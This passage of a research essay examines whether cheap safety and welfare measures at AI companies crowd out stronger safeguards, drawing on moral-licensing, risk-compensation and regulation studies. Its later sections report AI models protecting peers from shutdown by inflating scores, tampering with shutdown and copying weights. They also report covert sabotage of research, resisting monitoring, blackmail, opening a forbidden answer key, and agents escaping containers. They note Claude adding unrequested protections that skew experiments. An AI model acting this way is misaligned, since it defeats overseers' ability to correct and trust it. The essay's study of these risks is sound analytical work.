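Researchers have several theories about when each effect occurs, but the data do not support most of them. The credits theory predicts that people will not use a good act to excuse a bad one when doing so would make them look like hypocrites, as when someone campaigns against cheating and then cheats. Ferguson and colleagues found a licensing effect of 0.25 in experiments of roughly this sort, though it disappeared after correction. The credentials theory predicts licensing when the two acts are related and the second is ambiguous, but the experiments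 closest to this showed a slight consistency effect. Ferguson and colleagues had to count failing to do good as ambiguous, which is a rough substitute, but the results still did not support either theory when they classified the acts differently.

Donnelly and colleagues list a 2012 study by Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues in which good acts that cost people nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led to consistency. This may be because people learn more about who they are from a costly act. If this held for companies, a free pledge would be a worse start than an expensive one, even if both prevented the same amount of harm.

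The wider evidence for the cost theory is weak. Ferguson and colleagues compared experiments in which people imagined doing a good deed with ones in which they did it. Imagined deeds led to licensing (0.17) and real ones to consistency (−0.16), as the theory predicts. But many of the real deeds came from foot-in-the-door studies, and the difference was no longer significant once they controlled for that and for the type of second act.

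Other studies on Donnelly's list suggest that the effect depends on how people think about the first act. Thinking of it as progress towards a goal led to licensing, while thinking of it as a sign of commitment led to consistency. Recent acts led to licensing and distant ones to consistency. Most of these findings rest on one or two experiments each, and most of the experiments that the Berkeley group repeated from this literature did not replicate. Donnelly and colleagues say that the question is not well understood.

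### Whether anyone is watching

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* that many replications may have failed because they ran online, where participants are alone and can't see anyone react to what they do. If licensing is about reputation and not conscience, it should be weak or absent in that setting.

The meta-analysis covered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders rated how visible the participants' choices were. People who were alone or online got the lowest rating, people in a shared room such as a classroom got the middle one, and people who gave their answers directly to the experimenter got the highest. Before correction, the average effects were 0.13, 0.27 and 0.65. After correction, the effect was about zero at the two lower levels and 0.51 at the highest.

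Rotella and colleagues suggest that earning a good reputation takes more effort than keeping one, so a person who has just impressed an observer can behave slightly less well without losing the observer's good opinion. Observers do seem to make such allowances. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* cites research in which people condemned a hit-and-run less if they knew the driver had helped the homeless.

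The figure of 0.51 deserves less confidence than the size of the whole review suggests. It comes from 11 results with a total of 546 participants, an average of about 50 each, and its margin of error runs from zero to 0.79. In the corrected analysis, the data were about nine times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't, but one of six alternative versions did not favour an effect. No one randomly assigned experiments to be public or private, so the face-to-face ones may have differed in some other way that produced the licensing.

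Some other findings about audiences also fit the reputation theory poorly. Ferguson and colleagues describe one study that found licensing only when both acts were public and another that found it only when the second act was private. They also compared experiments in which the two acts appeared to have separate audiences with experiments in which they did not. If the reputation theory is right, separate audiences should weaken licensing, because a new observer wouldn't know about the earlier good deed. They found no significant difference, though few of the experiments used separate audiences.

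The finding that unobserved people show no licensing has also been challenged. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the correction Rotella and colleagues used pulls estimates towards zero, so a result near zero doesn't prove that there is no effect. The objection is reasonable, but Blanken's online replication, which had 940 participants and needed no such correction, found no licensing either.

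Researchers could test the audience effect directly with a fairly simple experiment that randomly assigns people to do a good deed in public or in private, then varies whether the same observer sees what they do next. Until someone runs this experiment with a large sample, the audience effect is a promising but unconfirmed explanation for a confusing set of results.

### From people to companies

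In companies, one person may do the good deed and another may do less afterwards. For example, a chief executive signs a pledge, but an engineer decides how carefully to check a model.

In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni tested whether an employer's good works affect its workers. They hired people for a real short-term job through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. In their working paper, which covers more than 3,000 people, 20 percent more workers shirked their main duties when the employer gave to charity. The version published in 2021 covers more than 1,500 workers and puts the increase at 24 percent. With a 24 percent increase, if 100 workers in a group of 1,000 would have shirked anyway, about 124 would do so when the employer gave to charity.

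This is better evidence than a story-writing exercise, because the participants thought they were doing ordinary work and their misconduct was real. It also shows how a gesture might do harm even if a company's leaders stay fully committed, since staff who believe their employer is careful might check their own work less.

However, List and Momeni inferred licensing from the pattern of results, which could have other explanations. For example, workers may have assumed that a generous employer would not check their work. The workers also had no lasting tie to the employer, whereas an engineer at an AI company may hold shares in it and may have joined because of its views on safety. Shirking at an employer's expense is also different from neglecting a risk to the public.

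By contrast, full-time American workers surveyed by Burbano and Chiles (2018) said they would be less willing to lie to an employer that did good works. They also felt a stronger moral obligation to such an employer. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do, but these answers suggest that a company's good works can also raise its employees' standards.

The best-known study of whole companies is *License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013), which found that companies with a record of socially responsible conduct were more likely to act irresponsibly later. The tendency was stronger under chief executives who tried to project a moral image, according to Nealon's account of the study for the University of California. Taken at face value, this would be a warning about AI companies whose leaders talk a lot about safety.

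But the companies weren't randomly assigned to do good works, so the fact that the good works came first doesn't show that they caused the later misconduct. A company that knows it has a problem may do good works before the problem comes out. A large company has more opportunities to do both good and harm, so the two can go together without either causing the other. The abstract of *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship* also notes that the link may run in both directions, because companies that have behaved badly often try to make up for it. If a company alternates between scandals and good works, some good works would come before scandals even if a scandal started the cycle.

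Famous cases have the same weakness. *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct* gives the examples of Volkswagen, which advertised its efforts to make its cars greener before its emissions scandal, and Enron, whose chief executive Kenneth Lay was a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed. Licensing could explain both cases, but so could deception, since a company that is cheating has a reason to look virtuous. These cases also became famous because they ended in scandal, and case studies rarely cover companies that published green reports and then behaved normally.

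### A test with a language model

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, ran a rare licensing experiment involving AI. They asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two language models, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Some participants also saw an energy label, which gave the five-star model an F and the three-star model a B. Both models were in fact GPT-4o mini.

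The label raised the share of people who chose the weaker, "eco-friendly" model from 4.7 to 39.3 percent. Among the 173 people who saw the label, those who chose that model used it about as much as the others used theirs. They wrote a median of 4.5 prompts, compared with 4 for the others, and their prompts were about the same length. If licensing had occurred, they should have used the model more heavily, because they had already done something for the environment.

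This comparison could easily have missed a real effect. With groups of 68 and 105 people, it could reliably detect only a *d* of about 0.44 or more, which is well above most of the corrected estimates. The participants also chose their own groups, so people who care about saving energy probably chose the efficient model and would have used it sparingly anyway. They were also less satisfied with it, although it was the same model the other group used, and this may have discouraged some of them from using it more.

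None of the experiments described above tested AI developers, so even a clear result would have applied only to people who use AI. No published study appears to have tested moral licensing among the staff or executives of AI companies. One may have gone unnoticed, but for now any claim about licensing at these companies is an extrapolation.

### How far this carries over to AI companies

AI companies make their pledges in public, the setting in which Rotella and colleagues found licensing. Many of their later decisions are much less visible. Outsiders can read a revised safety framework, but they rarely learn how many chips a safety team received or how long a test lasted. On the reputation theory, a company would relax its safeguards where its audience can see and is willing to excuse it. If a company also neglects safeguards where nobody can see, the theory doesn't explain why, because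 hidden neglect doesn't require a good reputation.

The theory could apply to an openly weakened promise, such as Anthropic's loosening of its security requirement in May 2025. Anthropic's reputation for safety might have reduced criticism of the change and made it easier to defend, without making anyone at the company want it.

In a typical experiment, the second choice comes minutes after the first, while a company may not face its next hard decision about safety for months. If recent good acts license worse ones and distant ones encourage consistency, as one of the studies on Donnelly's list found, the longer gap favours the stepping-stone view. Staff also change jobs in the meantime, so the people who make the later decision may have had no part in the earlier one. Competitive pressure probably has much more influence than either licensing or consistency, for example when an executive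 is deciding whether to delay a product worth billions.

Licensing at AI companies could still be large enough to matter. In the earlier invented example, a drop of 2 percentage points in the chance of a strong safeguard cancelled a gesture's benefit. If the safeguard was about 50% likely to begin with, that drop corresponds to a *d* of about 0.05, and no licensing experiment has been nearly large enough to detect an effect that small. The failed replications rule out a large general effect, but they don't rule out a smaller one that turns a gesture into a net loss, or a consistency effect that doubles the gesture's value.

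A company's own records could give more direct evidence than further experiments on students. If pledges act as credits, the records would show people arguing that the company has done its share, for instance when a manager turns down a request for more testing by pointing to last year's pledge. If pledges act as credentials, people would defend doubtful decisions by citing the company's character and leaving out the facts of the case. If pledges lead to consistency, people would win approval for expensive measures by arguing that refusing would contradict what the company has promised. Researchers with access to the minutes of safety meetings could count how often each argument appears and what the company then decides. People often give reasons that did not actually move them, so the counts would mean more if the researchers could compare similar proposals from before and after a pledge.

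Researchers could also run an experiment in which several hundred employees of AI companies decide whether an imaginary model is ready for release. Half of them, chosen at random, would first read a summary of their employer's safety record. Some would give their answers to colleagues and others would answer anonymously. The experiment could detect only a fairly large effect, and participants wouldn't face the pressure from rivals and shareholders that comes with a real launch. But it would provide some evidence on whether people who build AI respond to a good record as students and gig workers do.

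## Whether a weak measure takes resources or access from a strong one

Moral licensing depends on someone feeling that they have done their share. A weak measure can also displace a strong one without reducing anyone's commitment. It can use up money or people that the strong measure needs, make a system look safer than it is so that people take more risks with it, or interfere with the strong measure.

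### Money, staff and attention

A measure can't take more money from a safety budget than it costs, so a cheaper measure can take less. A weak measure that costs $50,000 a year displaces at most $50,000 of other safety spending, and none if the company would otherwise have spent the money on advertising.

A measure's cost matters less when it uses something the company can't quickly get more of. Suppose a company has four people who can study a model's activations well enough to look for hidden goals. If one of them moves to studying signs of distress, the company loses a quarter of that capacity, even though the work costs only one salary. A board's time is also limited. If it sets aside two hours each quarter for safety and spends 40 minutes of that on a rule about rudeness to chatbots, it has a third less time for other safety issues.

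Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts, some of whom expected AI safety and AI welfare to compete for funding, talent and regulators' attention. The experts' average rating was 4.3, close to the midpoint of a scale from 1 (the two efforts would mostly conflict) to 7 (they would mostly help each other). These answers are forecasts, so they don't show whether any competition has occurred. The sample also probably overrepresents people who think AI welfare is important.

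*Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that welfare research diverts resources from problems where people can check the results, such as privacy and fairness, and that funders should stop treating it as a priority of its own. The charge of diversion holds only if the money would otherwise have gone to those problems. Some money for welfare research comes from outside AI companies. The newsletter *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* (2026) describes a funding round by Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for work on potential AI sentience. Those grants don't come out of an AI company's safety budget, but Longview might otherwise have funded safety research. Longview also offers fellowships to people who want to move into the field, some of whom may leave safety work.

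No leading AI company appears to have published what it spends on AI welfare, or a safety budget to compare it with. Only partial figures are available, such as Anthropic's one welfare hire in 2024 and the more than 100 employees it was moving to safety and security in November 2026. These suggest that welfare work is much smaller than safety work, but they don't give a ratio because they are two years apart and neither is a total.

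The available figures don't show whether welfare work has reduced safety work. Even a small welfare team could matter, since it can take scarce specialists away from safety work. Published totals for each wouldn't settle the question, because a study of a model's internal states could count as safety or welfare, and a company could make either total look bigger by relabelling projects. It would help more to know what the welfare staff did before, which requests for safety staff or computing power the company turned down, and whether it turned down more of them after the welfare programme began.

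### False confidence

People who feel protected may take more risks, which economists call *risk compensation*. The best-known case is car safety. From the late 1960s, American law required carmakers to install seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. But Sam Peltzman, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. His data over time suggested that fewer people in cars were dying but more pedestrians were, as one would expect if protected drivers drove less carefully. His comparison between states did not show this pattern.

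Alma Cohen and Liran Einav reached a different conclusion in 2003, using records of how many people in each state actually wore seat belts. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by much less than the federal road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. Economists still dispute how much drivers compensate by taking more risks, but these findings make it unlikely that the added risk cancels the whole benefit.

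The amount of extra risk needed to cancel a protection depends on how strong the protection is. If a protection removes a share *p* of the harm from each use, and people then increase their use by a share *r*, the harm that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

(1 − p) × (1 + r)

Increased use can cancel the benefit of a weak protection much more easily than that of a strong one. If a protection removes a tenth of the harm from each use, total harm rises once use grows by more than about 11 percent, whereas use would have to double to cancel the benefit of a protection that removes half.

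Overestimating a protection can lead to more harm than having no protection. Suppose a company believes that a filter stops 90 percent of attempts to misuse its model, so it offers the model to five times as many people. It expects half as much harm as before (0.1 × 5). If the filter really stops only 50 percent, there will be two and a half times as much harm as before (0.5 × 5).

Drivers bear much of the risk of their own driving, while the worst risks from AI fall mostly on people outside the company. A developer that was never very worried about those risks has little caution to relax. But some AI companies have made risk compensation a formal policy, since their safety frameworks let them release a more dangerous model once certain protections are ready. This is reasonable if the protections work as well as the company thinks. But because the release depends on them, a safety test that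 overstates how well they work can do more damage than it would at a company that releases its models regardless.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident may be an example of false confidence. Mustafa Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, writes that the company ran roughly 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container. The agents built a message board inside an internal software repository to coordinate their attack. Without the containers, OpenAI might have run fewer agents or watched them more closely. If so, the containers led it to take more risk. If it would have run the same test anyway, the containers failed but did not lead it to take more risk. OpenAI's planning records might show which happened.

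### Welfare as a reason to refuse scrutiny

One measure can also directly obstruct another. The clearest dispute about this concerns AI welfare, because many safety measures involve doing things to models that they might dislike if they had feelings.

Xiao and colleagues worry that companies could use AI welfare to avoid accountability. They take no position on whether models can suffer, but they argue that nobody can measure it, because a company can train a model to show or hide any sign of distress that a test looks for, and because nothing would reveal that the test was wrong. When a fraud-detection system in Michigan wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, a lawsuit forced the state to change it, but a welfare test that missed real suffering would produce no comparable evidence of its error. They call AI welfare "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of being indifferent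 to the truth.

A company could exploit concern for AI welfare by presenting a fault, such as making things up or refusing harmless requests, as the model's authentic preference and leaving it unfixed. It could also turn away auditors by saying that probing the model would be invasive or harmful. Xiao and colleagues compare this with American farm bills that required people to report animal cruelty quickly. Supporters said the bills would help animals, but critics said they stopped investigators from documenting a pattern of abuse.

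They describe both tactics as structural possibilities, not current practice. To show that a company had used one, critics would need evidence that it left a fault unrepaired or refused an audit on the grounds of the model's welfare, and that it would otherwise have made the repair or allowed the audit. The second point is hard to prove because companies already cite privacy and trade secrets to refuse scrutiny, so they may not need the welfare argument. No such case is publicly known.

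Anthropic's ban on cruelty could take access away from safety testers, because the exemption for research isn't in the policy itself. An outside tester who insults Claude for hours to see whether it starts breaking rules has to rely on Anthropic to agree that the abuse isn't "needless". If Anthropic suspended a tester under the ban just before they published something embarrassing, Xiao and colleagues would have their first good example of a weak measure taking access from a strong one.

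They recommend that no appeal to a model's welfare should be able to stop an audit. A company could accept this and still do welfare research. They also want to ban making a model's release depend on its welfare scores, which is harder to accept. If models can suffer, this rule would prevent regulators from acting on the evidence until someone found an external check on welfare tests, which Xiao and colleagues think is impossible for current systems.

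### Safety measures that might harm a model

People at a company might also hold back a safeguard because they sincerely care about the model. Safety researchers confine models, monitor them, deceive them in tests, alter them and shut them down, and doing the same to a person would raise serious ethical questions. *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, finds a "moderately strong" tension between safety and welfare. It calls for measures that serve both where possible, and for preparation to handle the conflicts that remain. In *AI Welfare Risks*, Adrià Moret argues that reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could harm near-future systems, and sees a partial tension with safety.

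This ethical argument can be correct even if no company ever weakens a safeguard because of it, and a company might give up a safeguard to protect a model that feels nothing. Evidence of displacement would be staff cancelling a test that deceives the model, or reducing monitoring, and giving the model's interests as the reason.

None of Anthropic's announced welfare measures requires it to monitor, retrain or shut down its models any less. This is partly because the measures are cheap, and one that interfered with such basic work would not be. If the stepping-stone view is right about AI welfare, however, cheap measures will lead to stronger ones, such as limits on training, that would conflict with safety work in practice. People who worry mainly about safety would then have more reason to be concerned about the early measures.

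### Teaching a model that its welfare matters

Suleyman worries instead that welfare measures will make models resist control. He objects to the welfare passages in the constitution on which Anthropic trains Claude, because he expects a model trained this way to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections. He argues that AI more capable than humanity will already be hard to control, and that controlling it "may well be impossible" if it also believes it has rights. He asks readers to imagine that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had also believed that people were unfairly imprisoning them.

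This argument doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, because a false belief could affect behaviour in the same way as a true one. Suleyman has said he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*. He has also said Microsoft would not adopt measures like Anthropic's, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

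His argument applies mainly to what a company teaches its models. Storing old weights or banning cruel users doesn't teach a model anything, although later models' training data may include descriptions of these measures.

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) used about 600 questions and answers to train GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is conscious. The model's responses then expressed preferences that the training had not mentioned, including dislike of having its reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for autonomy and a lasting memory. Xiao and colleagues add that when the model was allowed to edit a proposal on AI transparency, it inserted clauses limiting surveillance of models' reasoning.

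The results support part of Suleyman's argument, because they show that teaching a model one claim about itself can change its attitude to oversight. They don't show that people lost control of the model. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), it remained "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks, and the effects were smaller in two open-weight models. The training also taught the model to claim consciousness outright, whereas Claude's constitution expresses uncertainty about it.

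Anthropic could run a better test by training two copies of a model, one with the constitution's welfare passages and one without, and comparing how often each evades monitoring or resists correction. If the copy trained with the passages did so clearly more often, that would be strong evidence for Suleyman's view.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) provides some evidence on whether concern for other models leads a model to obstruct safety research. The three researchers, who all work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Across seven settings, Claude acted in ways that suggested concern for another model's welfare 38 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 32 percent for the others.

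In one setting, the researchers asked each model to build experiments that might distress another model. Claude often added protections without being asked. In 29 percent of the experiments that involved an impossible task, it gave the other model a way to leave. But on the two kinds of experiment that the researchers considered most valuable for safety, only Kimi K3 ever refused, in about 1 percent of cases. The researchers saw no covert sabotage.

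An exit option that a researcher didn't ask for can still spoil an experiment. If the researcher wants to know how a model behaves after failing for hours, the models that leave early will be missing from the results. The researcher can remove the exit, but only after noticing it.

Cassel and colleagues also cite less reassuring findings. In a 2026 study, *Peer Preservation*, all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown. Their methods included inflating its test scores, tampering with the shutdown mechanism and copying its weights elsewhere. In another study, researchers wrote the start of Gemini 3.1 Pro's response, expressing concern about welfare, and the model then secretly sabotaged research that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw consent.

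The second study supports Suleyman's fear that thinking about welfare can lead a model to resist people. But Gemini comes from Google, which has announced few welfare measures for its models, and the eight models in the first study included some from companies other than Anthropic. Models evidently don't need a constitution like Claude's to behave this way, so removing the welfare passages from Claude's constitution might reduce the problem but wouldn't solve it.

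### Whether attention to welfare can make models safer

Others argue that welfare work can help safety. The essay *Understand, align, cooperate* concedes real tensions but argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people. Some of the experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed also said that tools for studying a model's internal states could help researchers find both distress and dangerous goals, and that a model that shares people's aims needs less coercion.

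*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) argues more specifically that developers may have a safety reason to track a model's internal sense of how well it is doing at its goals. The paper calls the welfare-like behaviour that changes with this sense *functional welfare*. A model that keeps failing might apologise excessively, lose confidence and start to cheat, whether or not it feels anything. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers artificially strengthened a model's internal pattern for desperation, and its rate of blackmail in a test scenario rose from 22 to 72 percent.

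Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether this happens without such interference by repeatedly telling the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B that its answers were wrong. They then gave it a chance to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65 percent of the time after seven rejections, compared with 49 percent after seven neutral replies. Almost all the increase came from opening the answer key.

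They also tried several kinds of extra training to make the model less frustrated. Some versions trained it on its own correct solutions to maths problems, rewritten in a calm or neutral tone, and some of these added practice at finding planted mistakes. The table shows how the trained models differed from the original, in percentage points. For the middle column, every model continued the same conversations, each containing seven rejections.

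| Extra training | Misbehaviour | Fixing an error in a solution |
|---|---|---|
| Calm solutions, with practice at finding mistakes | −18.5 | +3.3 to +5.5 |
| Neutral solutions, with practice at finding mistakes | −16.3 | About the same |
| Calm solutions only | −11.7 | −2.0 to −3.2 |
| A joyful personality | −29.2 | −5.2 |
| Documents that describe failure more positively | −39.1 | −22.7 |

The last two kinds of training reduced misbehaviour most, but they also made the model worse at fixing errors. In another test, the joyful model caught 24.5 percent of planted mistakes, while the original caught 40.5 percent. A company that made its models cheerful for the models' own sake could therefore accidentally weaken a safeguard, especially if it used them to check other models' work.

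Training on solutions with practice at finding mistakes avoided this problem, but it may not have worked by improving the model's functional welfare. Calm wording and neutral wording reduced frustration by similar amounts. The trained models also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, and the extra misbehaviour that rejection caused did not clearly shrink. Only the joyful personality and the documents about failure clearly reduced that extra misbehaviour.

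Jhaveri and colleagues were partly replying to Xiao and colleagues. They argue that functional welfare has an external check, because a measure of it is useful only if it predicts what a model does. In their experiment, readings of Gemma's internal frustration and desperation predicted misbehaviour. But artificially increasing desperation did not make Gemma misbehave more, so desperation may not have been the cause, though the increase was small.

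The reply works for functional welfare, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a model suffers. Xiao and colleagues could accept it without changing their view, because a model's cheating after repeated failure is the kind of observable problem they want developers to study.

The safety case would be stronger if frustration also led to misbehaviour in other models doing ordinary work, and if reducing it prevented more misbehaviour than the same amount of ordinary safety training. The experiment tested one model and did not compare reducing frustration with safety training. If work on functional welfare prevented more misbehaviour, a company could pay for it from its safety budget without displacing anything better.

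## Whether voluntary measures make the public and officials ask for less

A weak measure may satisfy voters, campaigners and officials who would otherwise demand more, even if it takes nothing from a company's other safety work. Researchers can test this more directly than most claims about crowding out, by telling only some people about a voluntary measure and then asking everyone whether they support a law. Nearly all of these experiments concern the environment. The best-known found that cheap measures reduce support for stronger ones, but several others found no reduction, or even a small increase.

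### When a whole industry does a little

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argue that companies can head off stricter government rules by adopting modest rules of their own. They tested this on three groups that press for environmental rules: ordinary citizens, activists affiliated with the bird-conservation organisation Audubon, and government officials.

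Participants rated their support for strict regulation on a 100-point scale. The experiments covered six environmental issues, including plastic packaging for food and drink, and neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. The voluntary efforts varied in two ways. Either the whole industry took part or only half of it did, and the companies made either a deep effort or a shallow one. Of the four combinations, shallow action by the whole industry is the closest to a gesture that every company signs. It reduced support in all three groups:

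| Group | Support without the voluntary effort | Support after shallow action by the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | 55 |
| Public | 50 | About 40 |
| Officials | 39 | 30 |

Modest voluntary measures reduced support for regulation by roughly a fifth in each group, among activists as well as the public. Action by half the industry changed opinion little, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to persuade its rivals to act too.

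It makes sense for people to lose interest in a strict law once an industry has largely solved the problem. A fall in support after a shallow effort looks more like complacency, because most of the harm remains. But some participants may have understood how little the companies were doing and still thought it a fair compromise.

### A cheap policy next to a costly one

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities found a similar effect with two government policies. In six experiments published in 2019, they asked people about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a much cheaper "nudge", a measure that steers people without forcing them. The nudge would require large electricity companies to enrol customers in a green-energy plan by default, while letting them opt out.

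In the first experiment, 201 people read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. One group could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent adopted the tax. The other group could adopt the tax, the green default, both or neither. In that group 55 percent adopted the tax, even though choosing the default didn't require giving up the tax.

A repeat with about 400 people found a smaller drop, from 72 to 63 percent, which could have been due to chance. But the effect appeared in most of the later experiments, and its average size across all the experiments on the environment was *d* = 0.30. The researchers registered their plans in advance for three of the six experiments, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

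Policy expertise did little to keep the green default from reducing support for the tax. The researchers surveyed 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Support for the tax was 76 percent among those who considered it first and 59 percent among those who considered the green default first.

The researchers also checked whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. They offered some participants a default unrelated to the climate, which enrolled workers in a pension plan. Support for the carbon tax was 44 percent with or without this default. In the same experiment, the green default cut support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent. The order of the policies alone doesn't explain the results either, because people who considered the tax first supported the default just as much afterwards.

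The researchers think a cheap measure gives people false hope of solving a problem without much sacrifice. Participants generally rated the green default as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would reduce emissions far more. But the default also reduced support for the tax among people who knew the tax was more effective, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Some people may have been looking for a reason to avoid a cost they disliked.

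### What happens when people learn how little the cheap measure does

The last carbon-tax experiment tested two ways of preventing the effect. One group considered the green default first and read that it would do little because most carbon emissions come from other sources. Another read that the government could use carbon-tax revenue to lower other taxes.

| What participants saw | Supported the tax | Supported the green default |
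|---|---|---|
| Tax first | 70% | 78% |
| Default first | 60% | 82% |
| Default first, with a note on how little it does | 72% | 79% |
| Default first, with a note that other taxes could fall | 73% | 84% |

Support for the tax returned to its original level when people were told how little the default does. Support for the default changed by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. If the same is true of companies' pledges, describing them honestly could keep most of their benefit and remove most of the damage to public demand for stronger safeguards.

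The result comes from a single experiment with fewer than 200 people in each group. The note raised support for the tax by 11 points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 21 points. The drop in support it was meant to reverse was smaller than in most of the earlier experiments and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

It is also unclear which part of the note worked. People who read that most emissions come from other sources learn that the default has little effect, but they are also reminded how much of the problem is left. That reminder might have increased support for a carbon tax even without any mention of a default. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that read about the other sources of emissions before learning of any cheap alternative.

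### Real pledges from Coca-Cola and Walmart

In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill tested how companies' own publicity affects public opinion. (ESG stands for "environmental, social and governance", a common label for corporate good works.) They expected little overall effect, because a voluntary effort could change how much people trust the company, whether they think a law is necessary or feasible, and how serious they consider the problem, and these changes could offset one another. Their two experiments had over 2,800 participants, recruited to resemble the American population.

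In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste and others did not. Everyone then judged a bill that would require customers to pay a deposit on each bottle, refunded when they returned it. Some participants also learned that Coca-Cola supported such a bill, and others that it opposed one. Both statements were true because the company has supported these bills in some places and opposed them in others.

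The pledges had no significant effect on support for the bill. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and more credible, but this didn't make people more likely to adopt its position. This is evidence against the common fear that a reputation for safety will help AI companies persuade the public to oppose regulation. As Kim and colleagues point out, the result isn't evidence about private lobbying. An official who trusts a company may listen to it more closely than a survey participant does.

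In the second experiment, they tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoid insecticides because fewer people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found the most crowding out on that issue. They described Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides and added support from the campaign group Friends of the Earth to make the efforts more believable. They also gave every participant arguments against regulation so that people would feel free to oppose it.

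Support for regulation was still about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale (around a seventh of a standard deviation) among people who read about Walmart than among people who didn't. The proposed rules were a ban on lawn and garden use, a full ban, and a labelling requirement.

The participants' other answers suggest that the effect was so small because two beliefs partly offset each other. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that someone was already fixing the problem, and those who thought so tended to support regulation less. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to fight the regulations, and that belief tended to go with more support. If the first belief lowered support by 2 points and the second raised it by 5 (invented figures), the total would be the 3-point rise. Kim and colleagues did not randomly assign the beliefs, so their analysis is consistent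 with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

These two beliefs closely match what critics and defenders of cheap measures expect. Both sides may be right about the same people. If so, a survey that measures only the change in support will find very little change.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the test of whole-industry action from Malhotra's experiments and found no crowding out in the full sample. Among participants who passed a manipulation check, a question checking whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, and the drop was only marginally significant.

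### Other evidence from voters and legislators

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, studied support for laws requiring practices that companies had already announced. They had in mind practices like sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. In two studies, they found that an announcement can increase support for such a law, although the effect depended on people's politics. This may be because the announcement makes people notice an issue they hadn't thought needed a law.

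These laws would require every company to do what some already do, while the strict regulations in Malhotra's experiments would have gone well beyond a shallow voluntary effort. A pledge might therefore increase support for making its own terms law and reduce support for anything stricter. The Walmart result doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because two of the three proposed rules were bans, so the explanation remains a guess that a new experiment would have to test.

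*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports a higher-stakes experiment with Swiss voters, run shortly before a referendum on a climate law. The researchers gave some participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured how people intended to vote and how much they donated to political causes. The offer did not reduce support for climate regulation. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. The estimates were precise enough to reject crowding out, and they suggest a modest rise in support.

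*Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023), an earlier version of the Swiss study based on 2,051 people, reports that participants also seemed to overestimate how much good the fund did. Critics of gestures worry about this kind of false confidence, but it didn't make the participants ask for less. People may think both that a fund helps the climate a great deal and that a law is still needed. But these participants could invest in the fund themselves, and people may react differently when a company acts instead.

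Some later work supports Malhotra's result. In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020) examined a debate in wealthy countries over whether to regulate what their companies do abroad. They concluded that voluntary initiatives can reduce public pressure for such rules. People at home rarely see how a company treats workers or rivers in another country, so they may be more willing to accept its account. The public has even less chance of seeing what happens inside an AI company.

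Legislators may also respond less when people put pressure on companies directly. *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (Druckman and Valdes, 2019) reports a survey experiment with American state legislators. The legislators considered a message from a constituent, and some versions mentioned *private politics*, meaning attempts to change companies' behaviour through tactics such as boycotts. When the message mentioned private politics, Republicans were less likely to say they would take action or change their position, and legislators from both parties were less likely to engage with the constituent.

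Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators expect less credit for a change that companies might make anyway, and that legislators may also feel less needed. This happened in the experiment without any company having to adopt anything, so campaigners who press AI companies for a pledge could lose some ground with lawmakers even if they never get it. However, these are answers to a survey, and legislators may behave differently when they face an angry public hearing.

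### Why the results differ

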